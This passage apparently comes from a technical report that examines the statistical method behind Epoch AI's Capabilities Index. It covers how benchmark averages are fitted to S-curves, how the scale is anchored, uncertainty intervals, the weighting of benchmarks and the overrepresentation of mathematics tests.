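Published scores seem to have changed little over this period. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the edition that Epoch used to argue that progress had sped up, and 126.2 in the later edition used for the table of scores near the start. Its 90% interval narrowed from about 18 points to about 9.

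Not all of that can be credited to the new method, because over the same months Epoch also added benchmarks and began to combine each model's settings into one entry. Either change can move a score or narrow an interval. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same data.

Epoch AI still uses least squares to estimate each model's capability in mathematics and software engineering, which it publishes as separate scores. These estimates use only the relevant benchmarks, with difficulties and slopes fixed at their values from the Bayesian fit.

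The intervals around these subject scores account for uncertainty in the benchmarks' difficulty and steepness, and for how much each score depends on a few particular results. Epoch typically takes 1,000 draws from the Bayesian fit, each with different values for difficulty and steepness. For each draw, it uses a technique called bootstrapping to make ten new sets of results, picking at random from the model's real results so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the model's capability to each set, which gives about 10,000 estimates per model.

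### Averages instead of single questions

In educational testing, item response theory deals with answers to individual questions. The statistician knows, for example, that Anna got question 7 right and question 8 wrong, and uses the S-shaped curve to model the probability that a pupil of a given ability answers a question correctly. Each question has its own difficulty and, in many versions, its own slope.

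The index applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. For MMLU, the input is a model's average score over about 16,000 questions. Ho and colleagues used averages because they preferred a wide range of benchmarks to detailed data on a few, and many benchmarks publish only an average. They probably could not have covered so many years otherwise, but the choice has drawbacks.

An average hides which questions a model solved. Two models with 50% may have solved the same half of a benchmark or opposite halves, and the fit treats them identically. This loss would be harmless under the Rasch model, a form of item response theory in which all questions have the same slope. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* gives the "sufficiency of sum scores" as one reason for the Rasch model's special status, meaning that the number of correct answers contains all the test's information about a person's ability.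 If some questions separate strong from weak test-takers better than others do, the total leaves out some of that information.

Another drawback is that neither method uses the number of questions behind a score. For a model that gets about half the questions right, chance alone produces a typical error of nine percentage points on a 30-question test, but only 0.4 points on a 16,000-question test. Least squares doesn't adjust for this difference. The Bayesian fit can do so indirectly, by estimating a higher noise level for the shorter benchmark, if enough models have been tested on it.

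The average may also not follow a single S-curve. If half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty close to 130 and the other half close to 160, a model at 140 solves nearly all of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, and so does a model at 150. Both score about 50%, whereas a single S-curve centred on 145 would predict a clear improvement from one to the other. Most benchmarks probably contain a smoother mixture of difficulties, for which one broad S-curve is a reasonable approximation.

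Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make the same questions count about twice as much in the fit, without adding any information about the models. Grouping wouldn't matter with question-level data, so the researchers recommend using it where they can get it.

### How well the curve predicts scores

The paper's main measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than guessing the average score every time.

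Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 among those with more than 40. This is a good result for a formula that describes each model with a single number, but it leaves sizeable errors. At an R² of 0.81, the typical error is about 44% of the normal spread of scores on a benchmark. If models' scores typically lie 25 percentage points from the average, the predictions are typically off by about 11. The formula fits some benchmarks much worse than average.

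These figures are also somewhat flattering, because they compare the predictions with scores that the fit had already used. A harder test came from an experiment in which the researchers tried a different curve. They replaced the S with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%:

expected score = α(C − D), but never below 0 or above 1

In this version, D is the capability level at which a model starts to score above zero, rather than the level at which it reaches 50%.

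The researchers compared the straight line and the S-curve by cross-validation. They divided the scores into ten parts and predicted each part using a fit to the other nine. The straight line did slightly better, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. The typical error was about ten percentage points for both.

These values are higher than the 0.71 average for separate benchmarks because they pool all the benchmarks. Much of the variation in the pooled scores comes from some benchmarks being much harder than others, and a fit that captures those differences gets a higher value. The average for separate benchmarks better measures how well a capability score predicts the order and spacing of models on a given test.

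Ho and colleagues also calculated AIC and BIC, two measures of how closely a fit matches its own data, adjusted for the number of values estimated. The S-curve did slightly better on both. If the researchers used the standard least-squares formula, their AIC implies a typical error of about 7 percentage points on the scores used in the fit, compared with 10 on scores left out of it. Part of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from fitting 253 values to chance features of this data set.

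Even so, an error of ten percentage points on unseen scores is respectable and suggests that the fit could usefully estimate scores missing from the table. This cross-validation doesn't test forecasts of future models, though, because most models with a held-out score still had several others in the fit.

The S-curve and the straight line fit the scores about equally well, but they imply different ECI gaps when scores are near a benchmark's ceiling. On WeirdML, the S-curve puts a score of 98% about 49 ECI points above a score of 50%, while a straight line with the same steepness in the middle puts it only 24 points above. A line fitted to all the scores might be less steep, which would reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it. The choice of curve has much less effect on estimates based mainly on middling scores.

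### What the credible intervals cover

A 90% credible interval is a range that contains the model's ECI with 90% probability, if Epoch's assumptions are right. It reflects how much the model's benchmark scores scatter, how many scores there are, and the uncertainty about how hard and how steep the benchmarks are. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6 and an interval from 133.0 to 138.0, which extends further below the ECI than above it.

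Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI rescales every draw so that they score exactly 130 and 150. Their capabilities are still uncertain, as other models' are, and the rescaling shifts that uncertainty to the other models' scores. If GPT-5 did unusually well on its tests by chance, fixing its score at 150 makes other models of its generation look slightly weaker than they should.

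The intervals don't include uncertainty from anything that the equation and the noise formula leave out. They are calculated as if each score strays from its expected value independently of the others. Suppose heavy training on competition mathematics inflated a model's scores on eight mathematics benchmarks. The fit would treat the eight high scores as separate evidence of high capability, even though they were inflated by the same training. The capability estimate would then be too high and its interval too narrow.

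Selective reporting has a similar effect, because the fit uses only the scores that exist. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks and from the choice of an S-curve over a straight line. The true uncertainty about a model's capability is therefore wider than the published range, and no one can tell from the draws how much wider.

The intervals can, however, overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two models. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 has one from 145.3 to 148.5. The data may still separate the two models even though their intervals overlap. If both models took the same hard benchmark, a draw that gives that benchmark a higher difficulty tends to raise both capabilities together, and the gap between them may barely change. To find out how likely it is that o3 is ahead, one has to count the draws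 in which its capability is higher.

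## Fixing the scale and placing new benchmarks on it

The fit gives how far apart the models and benchmarks are, but someone must choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. Benchmark results don't determine either choice, because the S-curve depends only on the slope multiplied by the gap between capability and difficulty.

### Why the results fix neither a zero nor a unit

Suppose a model has a capability of 2, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The gap is 1, so the expected score is 73%. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the model moves to 102 and the benchmark to 101, but the gap is still 1, so the expected score is still 73%. Every other expected score also stays the same, so no result could show which set of numbers was correct.

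We can also multiply every capability and difficulty by 10 and divide every slope by 10. The model is then at 20, the benchmark is at 10 and the slope is 0.1. The gap times the slope is 1 again, so the prediction doesn't change. For any stretch k and any shift d:

(α / k) × [(kC + d) − (kD + d)] = α × (C − D)

The zero point and the size of a unit are also arbitrary in temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, but they measure the same temperatures.

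Ho and colleagues point out that k can be any number except zero. A negative k would reverse the scale, so the best models would score lowest and every slope would be negative. The index's Bayesian fit prevents this by allowing only positive slopes.

The paper's penalty on large values would be enough to set the scale's zero and unit, because it is lowest when the numbers are small. But that zero and unit would depend on which models and benchmarks were in the table, so adding one model could change every score, and results from different months would be hard to compare. Both the paper and the index therefore use anchors, whose values are chosen and then held fixed.

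### WinoGrande in the paper, two models in the index

Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore score 50% on WinoGrande, a model at 1 should score 73%, and a model at 2 should score 88%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score about 93%.

The drawback is that the size of the unit depends on one old test. When the researchers reran their fit with around 100 extra scores, mostly from models released before 2023, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell from 1.05 units to 0.99, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Both shrank by about 6%, which suggests that the extra data mainly changed the size of the unit.

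The index uses two models as anchors instead. As Epoch AI describes it, the Bayesian fit first runs on a temporary scale, on which all the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. That scale would be a poor one to publish, because adding a very hard benchmark would raise the average difficulty and so lower every model's number. Epoch then converts each draw with a formula that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

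ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Epoch calls the two numbers arbitrary and says it chose them to give scores in a convenient range. One ECI point is a twentieth of the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which makes the unit easier to picture because many people have used both models.

### Converting between the two scales

In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The difference is 0.84 units, which corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 24 points. More exactly:

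ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (capability in the paper − 1.81)

We can check this against an early edition of the index, which Epoch AI used for its analysis of whether progress had sped up:

| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.2 |
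| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 139.8 | 141.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.8 |

The converted and published scores differ by less than two points, which is close for two fits to different data. WinoGrande, which is at zero on the paper's scale, converts to about 87, a little below LLaMA-7B. Converting yearly rates requires only the scale factor of 23.8, because the choice of zero point cancels out. A gain of 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale is about 13 ECI points a year.

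### What the anchors can distort

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the index and 46% higher in the paper's units, but neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

The distance between the anchors matters more, because it sets the size of a point. Suppose training towards the tests had inflated GPT-5's scores, so that its real lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10% smaller than measured. If Epoch set that smaller lead at 20 points, each point would represent a smaller difference in capability. A frontier gain of 14 points a year would become 15.6, and GPT-6 Astra would move from 166 to 170, even though the models' capabilities were the same.

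The other models' published intervals account for part of this problem, because they include random error in the positions of the anchors. That error most affects models far from the anchors. An error of 5% in the gap between the anchors moves a model at 140 by half a point and a model at 90 by two points. Together with the sparse data on old models, this helps explain why intervals are so wide at the bottom of the early edition, where LLaMA-7B's interval runs from 65.6 to 100.6. An error like the inflation of GPT-5's scores in the example would not show up in any interval.

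Even a small change in which GPT-5 reasoning setting anchors the scale would change the size of a point. At launch, Epoch gave a score of 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning, but in the early edition GPT-5 at high reasoning has that score. If the high setting was two points better on the old scale, a gap of 22 old points became 20 new ones, and every other gap also shrank by 9%.

Comparing two rates is safer. If the frontier gained 8 points a year in one period and 16 in the next, different anchors might change these to 10 and 20, but the second rate would still be double the first. This is why Epoch AI says that absolute slopes are meaningless but relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. So the claim that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024 doesn't depend on the choice of anchors.

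Any finding of acceleration depends on a point representing the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. If a point above 130 represented half as much capability as a point below it, then going from 8 points a year below 130 to 16 above it would not be an acceleration. Changing the anchors can't fix this, because it stretches the whole scale evenly.

Ho and colleagues repeated their fit with other benchmarks as the anchor instead of WinoGrande and found that most estimates changed very little. This shows that the calculation is stable, but the result was largely to be expected because, apart from the effect of the penalty, changing the anchor only relabels the scale. The check couldn't have revealed whether one part of the scale was stretched.

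### Whether equal gaps are equal gains

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Statisticians call a scale with this property an interval scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter.

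According to the essay, the index lacks this property, as does IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because statistical assumptions determine the intervals. IQ tests typically scale people's results to fit a bell curve. The index makes no such assumption about how models are distributed, but it does assume an S-curve.

We can see how much this assumption leaves open by relabelling the scale. Replace each capability with a number A that doubles every 10 ECI points, and each difficulty with a number B that does the same. The S-curve then becomes:

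expected score = Aˢ / (Aˢ + Bˢ)

Here s is the benchmark's old slope multiplied by about 14. The new version predicts exactly the same scores as the original, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one over the other. But if a model at 110 on the original scale has an A of 1, a model at 120 has 2, one at 160 has 32 and one at 170 has 64. The gains from 110 to 120 and from 160 to 170 are equal on the original scale, but on the new one the second gain is 32 times the first.

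Physicists faced a similar problem with temperature and solved it with theory. *AI Measurement Science* explains that we trust the height of a mercury column as a measure of temperature because we understand how mercury expands with heat. We have no comparable theory of how benchmark scores depend on capability. The textbook adds that testing experts disagree about whether an ability estimate describes a real underlying capacity or only summarises a pattern of answers. If it is only a summary, there may be no underlying quantity for equal gaps on the scale to match.

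Equal gaps on the index have an exact meaning, though a narrower one than "equal amounts of capability". On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 115, going from 110 to 120 on the index raises a model's expected score from 38% to 62%. Going from 160 to 170 has the same effect on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165. If equal gains are defined this way, the index can be treated as an interval scale.

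This definition is useful if it makes other patterns simple. Ho and colleagues found that the best scores rose in roughly a straight line over time. On the doubling scale, the same history would be an accelerating curve. The straight line is easier to extend, which is a good practical reason to prefer this definition, but it doesn't prove that capability itself rose steadily.

Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, five points seemed to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. If that held across the scale, a ten-point gain would always quadruple the time horizon, whether from one minute to four or from ten hours to forty.

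Even the narrower claim requires the S-curve to fit along the whole scale, and the data are only a weak test of this. Suppose we doubled all distances on the scale above 145. A benchmark that lies entirely above 145 would fit just as well as before, with half the slope. Only benchmarks that cover both parts could reveal the change, because their curves would bend at 145. WeirdML is one, with an expected score that rises from 20% to 80% between about 128 and 163. But once the fit had adjusted WeirdML's difficulty and slope, the bend would leave errors of at most about six percentage points, and the typical error in the paper's cross-validation was already about ten. The bend would therefore be hard to detect from one benchmark, though it might be detectable across many.

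Another reason to doubt the spacing is that people write new benchmarks in response to what current models can and can't do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore suggests that the apparent acceleration of 2024 may be partly due to how capabilities were measured.

In the paper's longer data set, GPT-3 has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 has 1.62 and GPT-5 has 2.61. The second jump is about 1.6 times as large as the first, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and that the scores of the oldest models are unreliable. Unequal spacing on the scale could also explain the mismatch, and people's impressions aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

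### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

Epoch uses "stitching" for what specialists in educational testing call test equating. It is easiest when many people have taken both exams, but few of the latest AI models have scores on the oldest benchmarks.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction of the index by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, identifies eight old question-answering benchmarks with no scores from any model newer than mid-2024. A 2026 model in the lab's table is therefore connected to these benchmarks only through a chain of other models and benchmarks. Most of the models tested on the eight scored around 90%. The lab had scores for only 6% of the model-benchmark pairs in its table, partly because it entered each reasoning setting as a separate model.

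Errors can build up along such a chain. Suppose a typical score is off by ten percentage points and the benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Near the middle of the curve, each score puts the model about four ECI points too high or too low. A single model that links two benchmarks contributes two such errors, so its estimate of the gap in difficulty is typically off by nearly six points. With 16 linking models whose errors are independent, the error falls to about 1.4 points, and it grows to about 2.5 points over three such links. The real fit also combines many overlapping chains, which reduces the error further.

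Adding more linking models doesn't help if their errors all go in the same direction. In the earlier example with Anna and Ben, the thirty pupils who sat both exams showed that Ben's was harder. If those pupils had all been coached for Ben's exam, it would have looked easier than it was, and Ben would have received too little credit. Similarly, if all the models that link an old general test to a new mathematics test are unusually good at mathematics, the fit will underestimate the new test's difficulty. Later models that take mostly new tests will then score too low.

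Epoch anchors the scale by setting the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points, which removes any error that stretches every part of the chain by the same proportion. It doesn't correct distortions that differ between parts of the chain. If the links above 150 exaggerate distances more than the links between 130 and 150, recent progress will look too fast.

### New benchmarks that nearly every model fails

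Linking is hardest when a benchmark is so new and difficult that almost every model scores close to zero. Such scores show that the benchmark is well above the models' level but not how far above, because the S-curve is nearly flat near zero.

Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark, and a model at 140 scores 1%. The log-odds of these scores differ by 0.70 over ten ECI points, so the slope is about 0.07 and the difficulty is about 205. If the weaker model had scored 0.5% instead, the slope would be about 0.14 and the difficulty about 178. On a 200-question test, the weaker model's two possible scores differ by one correct answer, so that one answer would move the estimated difficulty by 27 points.

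Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain and probably somewhat too high, because few models have done well on those tests. The estimates may err upwards because scores near zero rule out a low difficulty but are consistent with almost any high one. The Bayesian fit's assumption about typical slopes limits this problem, but it can be wrong for an unusual benchmark.

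FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest benchmarks in the paper's ranking, shows how this can happen. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, with an ECI of about 150, was still scoring below 10%. Assuming a score of 10% and a slope of 0.1 gives a difficulty of 172, and a lower score would give a higher difficulty. Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of 162.5, then scored 88%. Together, the two scores imply a difficulty of about 156 and a slope of about 0.33, much steeper than assumed. This curve predicts about 96% for GPT-6 Astra, close to the 98% that OpenAI reported. The calculation is rough because Epoch revised the problems in the meantime, but it suggests that a reasonable early estimate could have been too high by 15 points or more.

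Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty does little harm while every model fails it, since near-zero scores contain hardly any information about which model is better. But when a model first does well on the benchmark, the fit may score that model too high, then lower its score once other models also do well. The model's results on other benchmarks limit this effect.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make the benchmark look harder than it is. Suppose faulty questions limit the possible score to 84% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 160 would score about 82%. Fitting a curve with the same slope that rises to 100% would then put the benchmark's difficulty at 152. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab suggests giving each benchmark its own maximum score, so that saturation isn't treated as extreme difficulty. Epoch's correction of the old FrontierMath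 scores has a similar effect, but it requires knowing how many questions are faulty.

### Human performance as an anchor

Two AI models fix the scale, so a score shows how a model compares with other AI models but not with anything outside AI. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* makes this criticism and adds human test results to the scale. In principle, these results could let readers see whether a model performs more like an average person or an expert in the field.

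The lab ran into a difficulty with this approach in its later reconstruction. Most people score nearly perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. For its one-number version, the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Where the "average human" falls on the scale therefore depends heavily on which tests are included, so human results would be a less stable anchor than two models tested on similar benchmarks.

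The lab kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and put GPT-5's medium setting at 150 to match Epoch's scale. But Epoch now combines GPT-5's best results from all settings, so a point may not be exactly the same size in the two versions. This could explain some of the differences between their scores, as could the lab's different benchmarks, its separate entries for each setting and its human data.

*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* calls for scales that don't depend on which test-takers the researchers happened to include. Epoch's index can't fully meet this standard, because it infers a test's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it. METR's time horizon comes closer, since it grades tasks by how long they take skilled people, but the post objects that this uses time as a single proxy for every kind of difficulty.

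### How published scores change

Refitting the index with new data moves some scores more than others. The table compares the early edition, whose newest models date from December 2025, with the 2026 edition that supplied most of the scores near the start:

| Model | Early edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
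| o1-mini | 136.4 | 136.6 | +0.2 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 | −0.6 |

Scores near the anchors barely moved. LLaMA-7B, which is almost 40 points below the nearest anchor, moved by nearly five points. Its new score is still well inside its old interval.

Small revisions to scores can have a larger effect on rates of improvement. Google released Gemini 3 Pro eleven months after OpenAI released o1. The gain between them works out to 12.7 points a year using the early scores and 11.6 using the later ones. A trend line through many models should be steadier than a comparison of two, but it will still change a little between editions.

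A new method can also change every score at once. Alexander Barry's staff page at Epoch AI lists a report, dated 4 November 2026, on the switch to the Bayesian fit. Epoch also says it may revisit the two anchor values as new models and benchmarks arrive. Scores are therefore safest to compare within a single edition of the index, and a forecast that AI will reach 180 by some date needs to name the edition it uses.

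## How much each benchmark counts

Epoch AI sets no explicit weights for its benchmarks, but the fit weights them implicitly because some scores narrow down a model's capability much more than others. Epoch describes the index as giving more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal". A benchmark's weight for a given model depends on the benchmark's slope, its noise and how close the model's score is to the middle of the range.

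### Where the weights come from

On Epoch's curves, a score of 59% on WeirdML implies an ECI of 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI implies 140. For a hypothetical model with only those two scores, a simple average would give 145. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the fit instead gives just under 142, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure. A real model would need more than two scores to qualify for the index.

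ARC-AGI counts for more than WeirdML because its curve is steeper. Near the middle of each curve, one ECI point corresponds to 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If a score is typically off by 10 percentage points, the implied capability is off by 5 ECI points on WeirdML but only 1.9 on ARC-AGI.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let μ be the expected score, α the slope and σ the benchmark's noise level. One extra ECI point raises the expected score by αμ(1 − μ), and Epoch AI sets the typical error in a score at 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). Dividing the error by the gain per point converts it into ECI points:

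typical error in ECI points = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

The most precise way to combine several independent estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by the square of its typical error, which gives:

weight = α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ²)

Statisticians call this quantity "information". Doubling a benchmark's slope makes a mid-range score count four times as much, and doubling its noise makes a score count a quarter as much. For a given slope and noise level, a score counts most when the model is expected to get 50%. The formula is approximate because it treats the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise as known.

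Epoch's earlier least-squares method treated all errors of the same size alike, so its weight is the square of the gain per point, times a constant:

weight = constant × α²μ²(1 − μ)²

The old method squares the factor μ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score, so a score loses influence faster as it nears 0% or 100% than it does under the present method. When the expected score is 95%, the present method gives a score 19% of the weight it would have at 50%, while the old method gives it less than 4%.

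### ARC-AGI against WeirdML

The ratios in this table were calculated for this report by putting Epoch's published slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, into the two formulas, with a difficulty of 145.4 and the same noise level for both.

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score | Weight of ARC-AGI relative to WeirdML, present method | Same, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
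| 130 | 23% | 4% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 145 | 49% | 48% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 166 | 84% | 99% | 0.7 | 0.06 |

How much a benchmark counts depends on the model being scored. For a model near 145, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML. At 160, ARC-AGI is nearly saturated and counts only 1.6 times as much. Under least squares, it would already count less than half as much as WeirdML at that score. As frontier models improve, some benchmarks therefore count more and others less.

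The change of method matters most for steep benchmarks that are almost saturated. FrontierMath Tier 4 is very steep, with a rough slope of 0.33, as calculated earlier. At equal noise, a model's score of 98% on it would count about 85% as much as a score of 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, compared with only 7% under least squares. The present method makes good use of such scores if the noise really is small near the ceiling, but any faulty questions that remain now distort the index more.

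The formula gives the most weight to benchmarks whose difficulty is close to the model's own level. For a model at 120, a benchmark with a difficulty of 120 counts 14 times as much as one with a difficulty of 160, if both have a slope of 0.1 and the same noise. Epoch AI says that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. That is true for a strong model, whose scores on easy tests are all near the maximum, but not for the model in this example.

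### Whether these weights are reasonable

There is a good statistical case for the information weights. The WeirdML estimate has a typical error of 5 ECI points, and the ARC-AGI estimate has one of 1.9. A simple average of the two would have a typical error of about 2.7 points, which is worse than using ARC-AGI alone, while the information weights reduce it to about 1.8. If a single capability underlies all the scores and the errors are independent, equal weights would waste data.

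A benchmark's weight doesn't depend on how useful its tasks are. Adding some very easy and some very hard problems to a coding test would widen its spread of difficulty and lower its slope. The test would then have less influence on the scores of models in the middle, even though programming would be just as important as before.

The noise level includes luck and every other way in which models' results on a benchmark depart from what their general capability predicts. If a test measures an unusual skill, models' scores on it will scatter widely around the curve, or the curve will be nearly flat. Either way, the test gets little weight, even if it measures that skill perfectly. The index therefore depends mostly on benchmarks that agree with one another.

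Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the index, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.90, and the values ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. Some agreement is automatic, since the benchmarks are inputs to the index. The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so a lower correlation there needn't mean that it tests something unusual.

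A benchmark also counts for little until enough models have been tested on it. If only one has, the benchmark's difficulty can be fitted to match any score, so the score gives practically no information about the model's capability. If several have but the difficulty is still uncertain by 10 ECI points, the benchmark can't place a model on the scale more precisely than that, though it can still help show which of those models is ahead.

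### Splitting one benchmark into two

The weights also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

If two equally influential benchmarks imply capabilities of 150 and 140, the combined estimate is 145. If the first benchmark's organisers publish it as two halves, each implying 150, the estimate rises to about 146.7 and its error bar shrinks. Splitting every benchmark in half would make a model's error bar about 30% narrower without any new answers.

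The present method offers some protection against counting a test twice if it is split in half, but mainly for short tests, where chance errors are large. Halving a short test makes each half noisier, so the fit can give each half less weight. On a test as long as MMLU, chance hardly matters. Most of the scatter comes from models being better or worse at that kind of test than their general capability suggests, and that scatter would appear in both halves.

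Suppose this second kind of error is typically about 10 percentage points, close to the size of the prediction errors in the paper's cross-validation. Splitting MMLU in two would then almost exactly double its total weight, while splitting a 30-question test would raise its total weight by about 40%. Under least squares, both weights would double. Both methods have this problem because they treat the errors on different benchmarks as independent, and the errors on two halves of the same test are not independent.

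### Families of similar tests

Researchers often write several benchmarks of the same kind. Epoch AI's list has eight mathematics entries: four versions of FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K and ProofBench. A model can have scores on at most six of them, because Epoch drops an old FrontierMath result when the model has the new one. The list also includes two versions each of ARC-AGI and OSWorld, but Epoch states no similar rule for those. The software engineering entries include SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, Aider Polyglot and several others.

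FrontierMath is far harder than GSM8K, so few models will score in the middle of the range on both, and the two rarely carry much weight for the same model. Overlap is the greatest problem among tests of similar difficulty in the same subject, because heavy training in that subject can raise several scores at once.

The correlations between benchmarks give a rough idea of the problem's size. Among 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. (The same page later swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) Treated as ordinary correlations, these figures suggest that about 68% of the variation in scores is common to all categories, 11% is specific to a category and 21% is specific to an individual test. So about a third of the variation that general capability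 doesn't explain is shared within a category.

On that assumption, six equally informative mathematics tests tell us about as much about general capability as 2.2 tests from unrelated subjects:

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.34) ≈ 2.2

The fit counts the mathematics benchmarks as six separate ones, so mathematics would have nearly three times the weight it should. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the correlations are based on few models and depend on which models were tested on each benchmark. Still, it suggests that the overlap is too large to ignore, even though benchmarks in different subjects agree quite well.

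### When the tilt towards mathematics and coding matters

Extra weight on mathematics changes a model's score only if the model is stronger in some areas than others, and the leading models are uneven enough for it to affect their order. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The two models would tie in a weighted average of about 60% general index and 40% software engineering, so someone who cares mostly about programming could reasonably rank Fable 5.1 first.

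Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern across most generations of Anthropic's models, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. More mathematics tests in the index would tend to lower these models relative to their rivals, and more coding tests would tend to raise them. The index leans towards both subjects, so the two effects partly cancel out.

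If models always improved twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else, the frontier's yearly gain in ECI points would stay about the same, because the fit would give the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes. Those slopes would also give mathematics more weight, up to four times as much in the middle of the range.

When progress speeds up in only some subjects, the size of the measured acceleration depends on the mix of tests. Suppose progress on mathematics and coding tests doubles from 8 to 16 ECI points a year, while progress on all other tests stays at 8. The index will speed up from 8 points a year to about 10 if mathematics and coding have a quarter of the weight, and to about 14 if they have three quarters.

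Epoch AI accepts that this could have happened. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and that Epoch would like to include more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

Epoch's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering can't resolve the question. Epoch AI warns that these scores all rise at the same overall pace as the general index because they reuse the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. They also still rely on least squares, so a nearly perfect mathematics result has relatively less influence on a model's mathematics score than on its general score.

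### What happens when benchmarks are removed at random

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by randomly dropping some and refitting their model to the rest 100 times. The median estimate of frontier progress was 0.54 capability units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. The 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64, or about 10 to 15 ECI points a year.

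This suggests that no single benchmark was responsible for most of the measured progress, because the estimate would have fallen sharply whenever that benchmark was left out. But the paper doesn't say what share of the benchmarks each run dropped, and removing a tenth of them is a much weaker check than removing half. Some of the spread may also come from changes in the size of the unit, which in the paper depends on how the other benchmarks relate to WinoGrande.

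Randomly removing benchmarks can't reveal a bias that all of them share, and is unlikely to reveal one that many share. Similarly, a pollster who interviews only city dwellers would get similar answers from random halves of the sample, but would learn nothing about people in the countryside.

Suppose ten of the paper's 38 benchmarks tested mathematics or coding, and each run kept half of the 38. A typical run would keep about five of those ten, and most would keep between three and seven. Only about one run in 5,000 would keep none, so 100 runs would almost certainly not include one. The check therefore provides little evidence about how fast the frontier would rise without those subjects.

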